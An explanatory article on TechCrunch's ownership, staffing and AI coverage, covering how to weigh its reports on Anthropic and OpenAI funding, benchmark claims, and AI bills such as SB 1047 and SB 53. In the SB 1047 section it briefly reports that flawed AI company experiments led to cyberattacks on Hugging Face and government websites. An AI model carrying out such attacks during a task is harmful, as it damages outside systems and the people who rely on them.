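# TechCrunch and its reporting on AI companies, funding and policy

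## Who owns TechCrunch and who writes its AI news

TechCrunch is an American news site about startups and the technology industry, based in San Francisco. Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded it in June 2005. It writes mainly for technology founders and investors, and Axios' *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* ranks it among the most influential tech news sites in Silicon Valley. Much of its AI coverage is about the frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), the startups that build on their models, and the investors who fund both. Some of these stories are scoops, which TechCrunch published first from its own documents or sources.

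TechCrunch is free to read. It makes its money from advertising, sponsorship and events, according to Waugh (2025), in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*, an article in the British trade publication Press Gazette. It closed its subscription service, TechCrunch+, in early 2024. Because TechCrunch covers startups, some of its advertisers and sponsors will be companies and investors that its reporters also write about. Most trade publications are funded this way. This doesn't show that any particular story is slanted, but it is useful to know when reading a favorable one.

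Waugh cites figures from the analytics firm Semrush that show TechCrunch's audience shrinking by about 22% in seven months, from 12.12 million visitors in September 2024 to 9.4 million in April 2025. Similarweb, a rival firm, counted 10.5 million visits in May 2025, but that doesn't indicate a recovery, because visits and visitors are different measures. Of those visits, 58% came from the United States and 5% from the United Kingdom.

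### Arrington, AOL and the CrunchFund dispute

TechCrunch had ties to investors from the beginning. Arrington and Teare were partners in Archimedes Ventures, a venture firm. In 2007 the site launched Crunchbase, a database of startups and their funding. Arrington also invested his own money in startups while running a site that could make a startup well known. AOL, the internet company, bought TechCrunch in 2010 for about $25 million and kept Arrington on.

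The arrangement broke down in September 2011, when Arrington launched a venture capital firm called CrunchFund, with AOL among the investors. His partners were Patrick Gallagher and M.G. Siegler, who had written for TechCrunch. Critics objected that an editor who owns part of a startup gains when good coverage raises its value, and that the startup's competitors cannot expect fair coverage. Arrington argued that he had told readers he invested and that they could judge the coverage for themselves. AOL's chief executive, Tim Armstrong, at first accepted this as an exception to the company's usual rules. Arianna Huffington, who ran AOL's news sites, did not, and wanted Arrington off the editorial staff. Arrington replied publicly that AOL should either guarantee TechCrunch's editorial independence or sell it back to its former shareholders.

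AOL did neither, and he left that month. He no longer worked for AOL's own investment arm either, though this was unclear for a few days. The writer Paul Carr then resigned in a TechCrunch post that attacked the new editor. Ingrid Lunden joined in February 2012. Years later, in a statement to readers that Waugh quotes, she recalled "a tiny team limping after a founder coup".

The critics had the better argument, because disclosure helps readers judge the stories that appear but can't alert them to a critical story about a portfolio company that nobody wrote. Arrington had a point about independence, though, since AOL had invested in the same fund and was hardly neutral. Both Arrington and Siegler went back to writing for the site in October 2012, while CrunchFund was in business. TechCrunch has changed hands three times since then. The affair is a reason to look for disclosures in its stories,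 but it isn't evidence about the people who now cover AI.

### Verizon and Yahoo

The telephone company Verizon acquired TechCrunch when it bought AOL in 2015. Crunchbase became an independent company that same year, so its funding figures are no longer TechCrunch's own data. TechCrunch ended its annual startup awards, the Crunchies, in 2017. In 2020 its chief operating officer, Ned Desmond, left after eight years to join SOSV, a venture capital firm. Matthew Panzarino, who had run the newsroom, and Joey Hinson, from the business side, jointly took over his job.

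In 2021 the private equity firm Apollo Global Management bought Verizon's media business for $5 billion and renamed it Yahoo. Descriptions of TechCrunch as "owned by Yahoo" date from this period, when its modern AI coverage also took shape. TechCrunch Japan closed in May 2022. In 2023 Yahoo bought StrictlyVC, Connie Loizos's venture capital newsletter, and Loizos became TechCrunch's editor-in-chief that September, according to me.sh's *Connie Loizos*, a profile page that is not a strong source.

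The subscription closed a few months later, and TechCrunch laid off staff at the same time. Roush (2024), in *ME Burns among the TechCrunch layoffs* on the trade site Talking Biz News, reported the dismissal of Matt Burns, who had been at TechCrunch since 2008 and managing editor since 2017. TheWrap (2024) also named the technology journalist Darrell Etherington, the internet culture reporter Morgan Sung and the climate reporter Harri Weber, and reported that about half of the affected staff worked in business operations. Siegler, who had left the site long before, wrote in *The Crunch*, a post on his own site, that he would have predicted roughly this path for TechCrunch after so many changes of parent company.

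A year later, still under Yahoo, TechCrunch laid off fewer than ten more people, according to a Business Insider report relayed in *TechCrunch makes a small layoff* (Roush, 2025). The company explained both rounds in nearly the same words. In 2024 it cited a commitment "to align team structure with forthcoming business needs", and in 2025 it cited "aligning our team structure with our business goals". Both times it denied that it was cutting costs. That may be true, but its explanations are too general to show why either layoff happened.

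### Regent and the end of the European team

Yahoo announced on 21 March 2025 that it was selling TechCrunch to Regent, a Los Angeles investment firm. Neither side disclosed the price. Axios noted that the deal needed no regulatory review, which is normally required above roughly $100 million, so the price was probably lower. According to TheWrap's *Yahoo Sells TechCrunch to Regent*, Regent had bought Foundry, the publisher of PCWorld and Macworld, earlier the same week and already owned the streaming financial network Cheddar News. On paper, Regent was a better fit for a newsroom of reporters than Yahoo, which mostly aggregates other people's news.

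Loizos told readers at the time that the sale was "more like a software update rather than a system overhaul" and that the same team of journalists would carry on, but in Europe the team stayed intact for less than six weeks. Lunden, by then managing editor for international coverage, had her last day on 30 April, according to the statement that Silicon Canals printed. Romain Dillet, who had written more than 3,500 articles from Paris, left the same month. By early June, Mike Butcher, editor-at-large and for a time the site's only employee in Europe, had also left, as had the senior writer Paul Sawers, the cybersecurity reporter Carly Page and Natasha Lomas. Lomas had covered European technology law for more than a decade, and her exit left a gap in coverage of the EU's AI rules.

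Waugh puts the total at around ten. TechCrunch had not confirmed a number when the European startup site Sifted published its account, which Roush (2025) summarised on 2 June in *TechCrunch shuts European operations*. *TechCrunch continues sackings, wiping out its international desk under Regent* (Abraham, 2025) quotes Dillet's explanation on LinkedIn that the new owners "thought international startup coverage wasn't essential".

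Regent's chairman, Michael Reinstein, called that suggestion "patently false". In an article on TechCrunch, where he now also has the title of publisher, he wrote that the site was not leaving Europe. He said the changes were about "realignment and reinforcement", and that Foundry's journalists across Europe would supply the coverage. The responses that Tobitt (2025) collected in *Techcrunch owner says he is ‘doubling down’ on Europe after staff axed* were hostile. Catherine Shu, a reporter at the site until 2024, was shocked that he would publish such a piece weeks after laying off the whole European team. John Biggs, a former editor-at-large, told European founders to stop giving TechCrunch interviews.

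Most of this is anger from former colleagues of people who have just lost their jobs, and they are not neutral. The technology journalist Andrii Degeler made the most important argument. Foundry's titles specialise in areas such as consumer gadgets and corporate IT, and Degeler didn't think any of them had a fraction of the expertise in European startups that TechCrunch had just let go. Reinstein's reply doesn't address this. He may well have meant to keep publishing stories about Europe, but readers of Lomas or Dillet relied on thirteen years of contacts in Brussels or Paris, which TechCrunch lost when the reporters left.

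### The layoffs of December 2026

TechCrunch cut staff again in early December 2026. Roush (2026), in *Davis among the TechCrunch layoffs*, reported on 2 December that Dominic-Madori Davis, a senior reporter who had covered startups and venture capital since 2022, had lost her job. On the same day, Roush's *Producer Loconsolo among TechCrunch layoffs* named Theresa Loconsolo, who had produced more than 400 episodes of Equity, the site's main podcast. A day later, Roush's *Reporter Temkin among the TechCrunch layoffs* added Marina Temkin, another venture capital reporter, who had worked as a financial analyst and written for the data company PitchBook. A headline from that day also names an editor, "Ayer", most likely a misspelling of Ram Iyer's surname.

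The count of four departures is therefore a minimum. The notices on Davis, Loconsolo and Temkin include no total and no explanation from TechCrunch or Regent. Temkin announced her own departure on LinkedIn, and the count may miss anyone who left without posting publicly. Business Insider was laying off reporters and editors in the same week, so the departures may be partly due to conditions across the news business.

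None of the three had AI as her formal beat, but the cuts still affect AI coverage. Venture capital reporters often cover AI startups' funding rounds, and TechCrunch has just lost two such reporters. Temkin counted "breaking deal news" among her best work. Breaking that news takes sources at investment firms, which a replacement needs time to develop.

### The AI desk

Kyle Wiggers was the most prominent name on TechCrunch's AI stories during the boom that followed ChatGPT. He had covered AI for VentureBeat, another technology site, before joining TechCrunch as a senior reporter in March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT came out. He was promoted to AI editor in March 2025, about a week before Yahoo announced the sale (Roush, 2025, *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*). He left that June for a communications job with an unnamed employer (Roush, 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*).

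Journalists often move into public relations, and Wiggers's move alone is no reason to judge his earlier stories differently. A reader might still want to know whether he had covered his new employer, especially in his last few months of stories.

Devin Coldewey, a writer and photographer in Seattle who had joined the site long before the boom, also covered AI in these years, along with science, gadgets and many other subjects. Maxwell Zeff joined from Gizmodo in July 2024. *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer* (Roush, 2024) gave his beat as consumer news and artificial intelligence. He left for WIRED in October 2025. TechCrunch had lost both of its best-known AI reporters within about four months, and neither was laid off.

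Rebecca Bellan and Russell Brandom succeeded them. Bellan had joined TechCrunch in 2021 and covered transportation before moving to AI as a senior reporter. She wrote on social media that she wanted to look at how people use AI, how governments regulate it and "where the hype cracks". Brandom joined as AI editor. He had been US technology editor at Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the rich West, according to Talking Biz News' *TechCrunch hires Brandom as AI editor*, and before that he had spent ten years at The Verge, partly as a policy editor. Their backgrounds suggest they were better prepared to cover regulation than product launches, but don't show whether the coverage shifted that way.

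Other people left during the same period. Talking Biz News' *TechCrunch seeks a senior reporter in San Francisco*, a page that collects the trade site's notices, reports that deputy managing editor Karyne Levy went to VentureBeat and that Aria Alamalhodaei, who covered space and defence, also left. The page includes TechCrunch's advertisement for a new senior reporter, who had to live in the San Francisco Bay Area and enjoy "competing to break the stories that matter". So Regent was hiring as well as cutting, but the new job was in the Bay Area, some months after TechCrunch had let its reporters in London and Paris go.

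As of the first week of December 2026, Brandom and Bellan appear to be TechCrunch's AI desk. No notice of either one's departure has appeared, and neither is among the four people known to have lost their jobs that week. This doesn't confirm that they are still there, because the layoffs were only days old and their full extent was unknown. Readers can check the author pages on TechCrunch's site, though such pages can stay up long after a writer leaves.

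### Checking the byline and the date

TechCrunch's owners and AI writers have changed so much that "TechCrunch reported" means little unless the reader knows who wrote the article and when. From the date, the reader can work out who owned the site and which AI specialists worked there.

| Date of the story | Owner | Staff with AI as a main beat |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to June 2024 | Yahoo, under Apollo | Wiggers |
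| July 2024 to March 2025 | Yahoo, under Apollo | Wiggers, Zeff |
| April to mid-June 2025 | Regent | Wiggers as AI editor, Zeff |
| Mid-June to October 2025 | Regent | Zeff, then also Bellan and Brandom |
| From November 2025 | Regent | Brandom as AI editor, Bellan |

The boundary in spring 2025 is approximate because the companies announced the sale on 21 March and expected to close it "in the coming weeks". A story isn't less reliable because its writer is missing from the table. Lomas wrote about AI law for years without belonging to an AI desk, and Temkin and Davis, who wrote about funding rounds, covered investors for a living. Technical claims under an unfamiliar byline call for more caution, and readers can quickly look up the writer's other work. Reinstein writes on behalf of the owner, so a piece under that byline should count as a company statement.

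## How to weigh its reports on AI companies and their funding

After the byline and date, the next thing to check in a TechCrunch story is how the writer got the information. The site's reports on AI companies are scoops, follow-up reports, rewritten company announcements or analysis. A reader can usually tell which from the headline and first two paragraphs.

In a scoop, TechCrunch cites evidence it gathered itself, using phrases like "documents obtained by TechCrunch" or "sources told TechCrunch". The best-known AI example is *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (April 2023), by Kyle Wiggers, Devin Coldewey and Manish Singh. A scoop based on documents is strong evidence of what the documents contain. Claims from unnamed sources are weaker evidence, because readers can't tell how many people spoke or why. A founder raising money, for instance, benefits if investors read that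 the round is filling up.

"Reportedly" usually signals a follow-up report, which mainly retells what another outlet found, as in the headline *Anthropic reportedly ups its next funding round to $3.5B* (February 2025). Such a story is only as reliable as the one it credits, and five follow-up reports on the same scoop still count as one piece of evidence, so it's better to find and cite the original.

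Much of TechCrunch's daily news consists of company announcements, with headlines that use verbs such as "announces", "launches" and "says". One example is Anthony Ha's *Anthropic says it's committing 5% of its shares to a 'public benefit fund'* (October 2026). That headline is evidence that Anthropic made a promise, but not that it will keep it. The company's own post is a better source for the exact terms.

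Analysis pieces often have a question as a headline. Tim Fernholz's *Who's really in charge at Anthropic after the IPO?* came out in October 2026, the day after Anthropic published the filing for its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange). Readers can check the facts behind such a piece. Under Anthropic's share structure, a trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Which of them is "really" in charge is a matter of judgment, and the value of Fernholz's judgment depends on how well he argues for it.

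Many stories mix these kinds. A follow-up report may include a new comment from the company, and a launch story may include a reporter's own test of the product, so it makes sense to weigh each claim separately.

### The Claude-Next pitch deck

In 2023, Wiggers, Coldewey and Singh obtained the pitch deck (the slides a company uses to ask investors for money) for Anthropic's Series C funding round. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* is a credited excerpt with the main figures. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned a "frontier model", tentatively called "Claude-Next", ten times as capable as the most powerful AI at the time. Building it would cost $1 billion over 18 months.

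According to the story, Anthropic also expected to need on the order of 10^25 floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and implied that it would use clusters of tens of thousands of graphics chips. These numbers are consistent. If 10,000 chips each do 10^14 useful operations per second, the cluster does 10^18 per second and finishes in 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

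The comparison that came with the estimate was wrong, though. The story called 10^25 "several orders of magnitude" more than the biggest models of the time, which would mean at least a hundred times more. Google's Minerva, from June 2022, had already taken about 3 × 10^24, so 10^25 was only about three times more. Later estimates for GPT-4, which was three weeks old when the story ran, are around 2 × 10^25, twice Anthropic's figure, though these are very uncertain. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or the reporters made the mistake, but it shows that an accurate report of a document can still misinterpret its numbers.

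Anthropic told investors that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". These two passages drew the most attention.

All this is good evidence of what Anthropic was telling investors in early 2023. It's much weaker evidence of what Anthropic privately expected, since a pitch deck is a sales document. It's no evidence of what would happen, which can only be learned by comparing the plan with later events.

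Anthropic's plan to raise $5 billion in two years was too modest. The company closed its Series C in May 2023 with $450 million, and by March 2024 Amazon had invested $4 billion and Google $500 million, which brought the total to almost exactly $5 billion in one year. Amazon announced another $4 billion that November, and a Series E round in March 2025 added $3.5 billion. The two-year total was more than $12 billion, counting money promised as well as money paid.

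The claims about the model are harder to check. Anthropic released Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet within the 18 months, but nothing called Claude-Next. Capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether any of these models was "ten times more capable" than the best AI of early 2023. The claim about automating the economy looks less extravagant than it did in 2023, because Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). But revenue measures what customers pay, not how much work the models take over.

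The prediction about an uncatchable lead can't be tested yet, because it concerns the models that come after those of 2025 and 2026. The record so far doesn't favour it. OpenAI had a large early lead, but by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as "playing catch-up" to Anthropic. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) called supremacy in AI "fleeting". A milder version of the prediction has held up better, since few companies can now afford to compete at the frontier.

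### Why the deck worried people

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had finished its first Claude model, but it held the model back, partly to avoid setting off a race between labs. Less than a year later it was telling investors that whoever led in 2025 and 2026 would stay ahead. If a lab believes that, it gains more from being early than from being careful. Its rivals can reach the same conclusion, and they have more reason to hurry once they know that Anthropic has reached it.

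The money Anthropic raised with this sentence paid for chips and training runs that put pressure on rivals, whatever the company privately thought. Every startup may promise investors a lasting advantage, in which case the sentence itself shows only what sells.

Anthropic justifies building frontier models by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part. It also argues that researchers need the most capable models to study dangers that appear only in them, and that a frontier lab has a say in industry norms and regulation that an outsider lacks. There is a commercial side too, because businesses also want models that follow instructions and whose workings someone can explain, as a Fortune feature on chief executive Dario Amodei points out.

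The weak point is the claim about norms, which assumes that the careful lab changes the others and not the other way round. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic softened the central commitment of its safety framework, on the grounds that one-sided pledges don't survive when rivals have no such limits. In that case, competition changed Anthropic. That September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made the harsher charge that the two companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* treats even Amodei's published warnings as a pitch to investors. The warnings may still be sincere, since someone can believe a thing and also profit from it, but the possible financial motive is a good reason to want documents like the 2023 deck alongside the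 public essays.

### Funding rounds and valuations

A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for their shares in a funding round. The company doesn't receive that amount. In March 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic was raising $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. If the $4.1 billion includes the new money (a "post-money" valuation), the investors get 300 ÷ 4,100, or about 7.3% of the company. If it doesn't ("pre-money"), the company is worth $4.4 billion after the deal and they get about 6.8%. Reporters don't always specify which kind of valuation they mean. The rounds Anthropic has closed since 2025 are easier to compare because it announced a post-money figure each time.

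| Anthropic round | New money | Valuation, new money included | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported March 2023 | $300 million | $4.1 billion (assumed) | 7.3% |
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

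Anthropic sold a similar fraction of itself each time, while the price of that fraction rose more than two hundredfold. The rise in valuation also overstates what earlier investors gained. Between the Series G, which Fortune (2026) put at $380 billion, and the Series H, the valuation grew by a factor of 2.5. But $65 billion of the increase was new cash, so the existing shares rose from $380 billion to about $900 billion, a factor of 2.4. Investors would realize that gain only when they sold.

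The verb in a funding story matters as much as the number, because "in talks" means that the terms can still change or the deal can fall through. Anthropic closed the $3.5 billion round at that amount a week after TechCrunch's February 2025 story, but the word "ups" in the headline shows that the target had already changed once. The amount changed much more in a later round. At the end of 2025 Anthropic signed preliminary terms for $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, and six weeks later it closed with $30 billion at $380 billion, so a reader who had recorded the first amount as "raised" would have been wrong by a factor of three.

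"Raised" normally means that investors have signed, and "committed" that they have promised money which may arrive later or only on conditions, but headlines blur the two. Most of the money in OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025, for example, was to come later in the year, and the total could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of December. Anthropic's $65 billion Series H includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon (Anthropic, 2026). Adding the full round to a total that already contains those promises counts the $15 billion twice.

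Funding stories also quote "run-rate revenue", usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, while its actual revenue for the first six months of the year was $16.3 billion. Both figures can be right for a company growing that fast, but only the $16.3 billion is money it had earned.

Since November 2026, Anthropic has had to publish its accounts as a listed company, which gives readers a better source on its finances than leaks. The accounts also need careful reading. Xinhua reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, three times the company's revenue. For at least the first half of the year, most of the loss was an accounting effect of a steep rise in the value of securities Anthropic had issued that convert into shares. Outlets also gave different figures for the size of the IPO. CBS News' *Anthropic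 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave $81.3 billion, which is 980 million shares at $83 each. Other headlines gave $107.3 billion because they included about $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately at the same time to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

### OpenAI from ChatGPT to the restructuring

TechCrunch has covered OpenAI closely, but it has rarely been first with the biggest news. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the next day Wiggers published *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*. The headline names the underlying model rather than ChatGPT. That was a fair reading of OpenAI's announcement, which presented the chatbot as a research preview, and few people foresaw what it would become. The story is useful as a record of what OpenAI disclosed at launch. Wiggers's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a multimodal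 AI that it claims is state-of-the-art* (March 2023) is also based on an announcement, and the words "it claims" make clear that the assessment is OpenAI's.

*OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation* (April 2023), by Jagmeet Singh and Ingrid Lunden, was original reporting based on documents that TechCrunch had seen. The range in the headline is a good sign, since the evidence didn't establish a single valuation. The sale covered only about 1% of the company, so a small group of buyers set the price for all of it.

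On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining in a blog post only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back within five days. The important facts in between came mostly from people inside the company who spoke to other outlets. The Verge reported that the board was discussing Altman's return, and Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter about a possible breakthrough. TechCrunch's coverage consisted mainly of follow-up reports, public statements and commentary, and none of the turning points seems to have been its scoop. Its stories are useful for the order of events, but they add little to the outlets they credit on why the board acted. Anything written that week also predates most of what directors and executives later explained.

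OpenAI itself supplied most of the facts in the coverage of its 2025 restructuring. A nonprofit had controlled the company since its founding, and OpenAI had planned to loosen that control to raise money more easily. *OpenAI reverses course, says its nonprofit will remain in control of its business operations* (May 2025) reported the change of plan. Russell Brandom covered the outcome in *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization* (October 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with about 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%. These stories are reliable on the terms OpenAI announced. But an announcement can't establish whether a foundation with about a quarter of the shares is "in control", because that depends on its right to appoint directors and how it uses that right.

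The headline of Brandom's *OpenAI fought dirty on career-making math problem, says NYU mathematician* (September 2026) is evidence that a mathematician made this accusation, but readers need to hear OpenAI's side before repeating it as fact.

### The o3 benchmark report

Some of TechCrunch's most useful work on OpenAI did not depend on leaks. In *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (April 2025), Wiggers compared two public scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. OpenAI's o3 model scored slightly over 25% when the company demonstrated it in December 2024, while earlier models scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch then tested the version that OpenAI released to the public in April and got about 10%. Talk With Rattan's *OpenAI’s o3 Scores Less Than Half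 of Claimed Score in FrontierMath Test* (2025), from a minor site, gives the same two o3 scores.

OpenAI said that these were different models. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had tuned the released o3 for everyday use and speed, Candid.Technology reported. The tests also differed, because Epoch used a newer set of problems and OpenAI had let the December model do far more computing per answer. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score close to Epoch's. So OpenAI had advertised a result that its customers couldn't get from the product, but it hadn't invented the 25%, and Wiggers's "implied" is the right word.

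The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, also found the released o3 clearly weaker than the preview. Epoch's result is also more credible because Epoch published a result that was embarrassing for OpenAI, even though OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath. That funding had raised doubts about the benchmark's independence in January 2025.

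The episode also shows that other outlets can credit TechCrunch with figures it didn't produce. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* attributes the figure of about 2% for rival models to TechCrunch, although Epoch had published it. A reader who sees "according to TechCrunch" next to a benchmark score should check who ran the test.

The scores an AI company publishes on launch day can still change. In September 2026 OpenAI sent reporters an embargoed draft of its post on the Astra model, with a score of 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 test. Fortune (2026) compared the versions and found that the published post gave 99.99%. The post's score for Anthropic's rival Fable 5.1 also changed, from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and then to 83% the next day. OpenAI said changes between a draft and the final version were normal. A reporter who files from the draft, or in the first hour, can therefore report scores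 that are out of date by evening, even if they copied every number correctly.

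## How to read its coverage of AI regulation and AI risk

Policy stories are easier to check than funding stories, because the law or bill behind them is public. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes safety requirements on systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. It also sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for the most powerful ones.

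### The EU AI Act with and without Natasha Lomas

The rules for general-purpose models were among the hardest parts of the EU AI Act to negotiate, and Natasha Lomas covered the negotiations for TechCrunch from Europe. In *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules for apps, not model-makers* (November 2023), she reported the French startup's argument that the law should regulate products and not the underlying models. The governments of France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for model makers, while the European Parliament wanted binding duties. The obvious weakness in Mistral's position is that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's model often can't see how that model was trained, so it would have a duty that only the model's maker could fulfil.

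Lomas's *EU lawmakers bag late night deal on 'global first' AI rules* (December 2023) reported the compromise. Every maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, and makers of the most powerful ones also have to test for wider risks to society. The law presumes that a model is in the second group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 would probably exceed that threshold.

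Since Lomas and the rest of the European team left, TechCrunch has covered the Act mainly through official statements and company decisions. It no longer regularly reports on the bargaining before a decision. *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice* (July 2025) is typical of this coverage. Anna Heim's *The EU AI Act aims to create a level playing field for AI innovation* (August 2025) is a useful introduction to which rules apply when.

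Official statements go out of date quickly. *EU says it will continue rolling out AI legislation on schedule* (July 2025) accurately reported the European Commission's refusal to pause the AI Act. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

### What SB 1047 required and what TechCrunch told readers

California's SB 1047 is a better test of TechCrunch because the fight over the bill was among the companies and investors its reporters know best. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to reduce catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass deaths or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of control. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some expensive adaptations of them.

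Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and adopt a written safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents.

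Maxwell Zeff's explainer, *California's AI bill, SB 1047, aims to prevent AI disasters, but Silicon Valley warns it will cause one* (August 2024), covers most of this accurately. For example, Zeff calculated that a company could pay up to $10 million for a first violation involving a $100 million model and $30 million for a later one. Both figures follow from the bill, which capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

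The bill covered only models that exceeded both its cost and computing power thresholds, and GPT-4 probably used only about a fifth of the necessary computing power. Zeff illustrated the cost threshold with Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train, which could mislead readers into thinking the bill covered it.

The article opens with the claim that, outside science fiction films, there was no precedent for AI systems killing people or being used in massive cyberattacks. Taken literally, this was wrong, because a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The claim was fair if Zeff meant large models of the kind the bill covered and disasters on the scale it described. Even then, the opening is loaded because it presents the lack of past disasters as the first thing to know about a bill meant to prevent future ones.

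A reporter could no longer open with that claim without qualifying it. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments by AI companies that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Still, nobody has shown that these attacks caused damage near the $500 million in the bill, and they began in the companies' own tests, whereas Zeff was writing about bad actors.

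### Who gets to speak in the explainer

Zeff gave supporters and opponents a section each, and the opponents' section is longer. Among the supporters, he quoted Wiener, who argued against waiting for harm before acting, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. He also noted that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it. The opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, large technology companies and startup founders.

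The extra space isn't strong evidence of bias, because the opponents were a varied group with different objections. Zeff also reported a conflict of interest on the supporters' side. Hendrycks had a stake in a startup that might have profited from the audits, and he gave it up after criticism. Andreessen Horowitz had far more money at stake, though TechCrunch's readers probably already know that the venture capital firm invests in AI.

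Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* recommends a TechCrunch piece as "a very basic explainer" of the bill. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, wanted the governor to sign the bill, so at least one well-informed supporter didn't find TechCrunch's account hostile.

The article is weaker at checking the claims it quotes, which it mostly leaves untested. Jeremy Nixon, who runs an AI startup, told TechCrunch that all models probably have "hazardous capabilities as defined by the bill". That term comes from an early version of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, shows that the term covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. Models can clearly differ in whether they meet that definition. The final bill dropped the term and excluded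 harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

A reader would learn more from an exchange in the comments under Aaronson's post than from another executive's prediction about innovation. Nick Moran objected that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would have to plan for what other people might turn it into. They could combine it with software that didn't exist yet, and Moran saw no way to test for that in advance. Aaronson replied that anyone with the weights can cheaply train away a model's safeguards, so a bill that ignored modified versions would achieve little. Both points are right, which is why the bill was so hard on open models.

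### The veto and SB 53

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly on advice from Anthropic, as Zeff reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote, taking advice from Anthropic*. Wiener told TechCrunch that the new version had "addressed the core concerns". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called the changes "window dressing", according to Columbia Journalism Review.

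The same Columbia Journalism Review article slightly overstated the limits on the state's attorney general when it reported that the office could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a dangerous event. Under the final text, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a company, and could seek penalties for a violation that created an imminent threat to public safety.

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, and that this could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. TechCrunch's report, *Gov. Newsom vetoes California's controversial AI bill, SB 1047*, is reliable on his stated reasons because it relays his own explanation. Readers can't tell from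 that explanation how much the lobbying influenced him.

Wiener followed with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Zeff covered its revival in July 2025 and Anthropic's endorsement that September. Rebecca Bellan reported the signing, exactly a year after the veto, in *California Governor Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill SB 53* (September 2025), and also discussed the law on the Equity podcast. The versions differ enough that a story about one is a poor guide to another.

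| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish safety practices and report serious incidents |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required unless the developer could rule out hazards | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, from 2026 | No |
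| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

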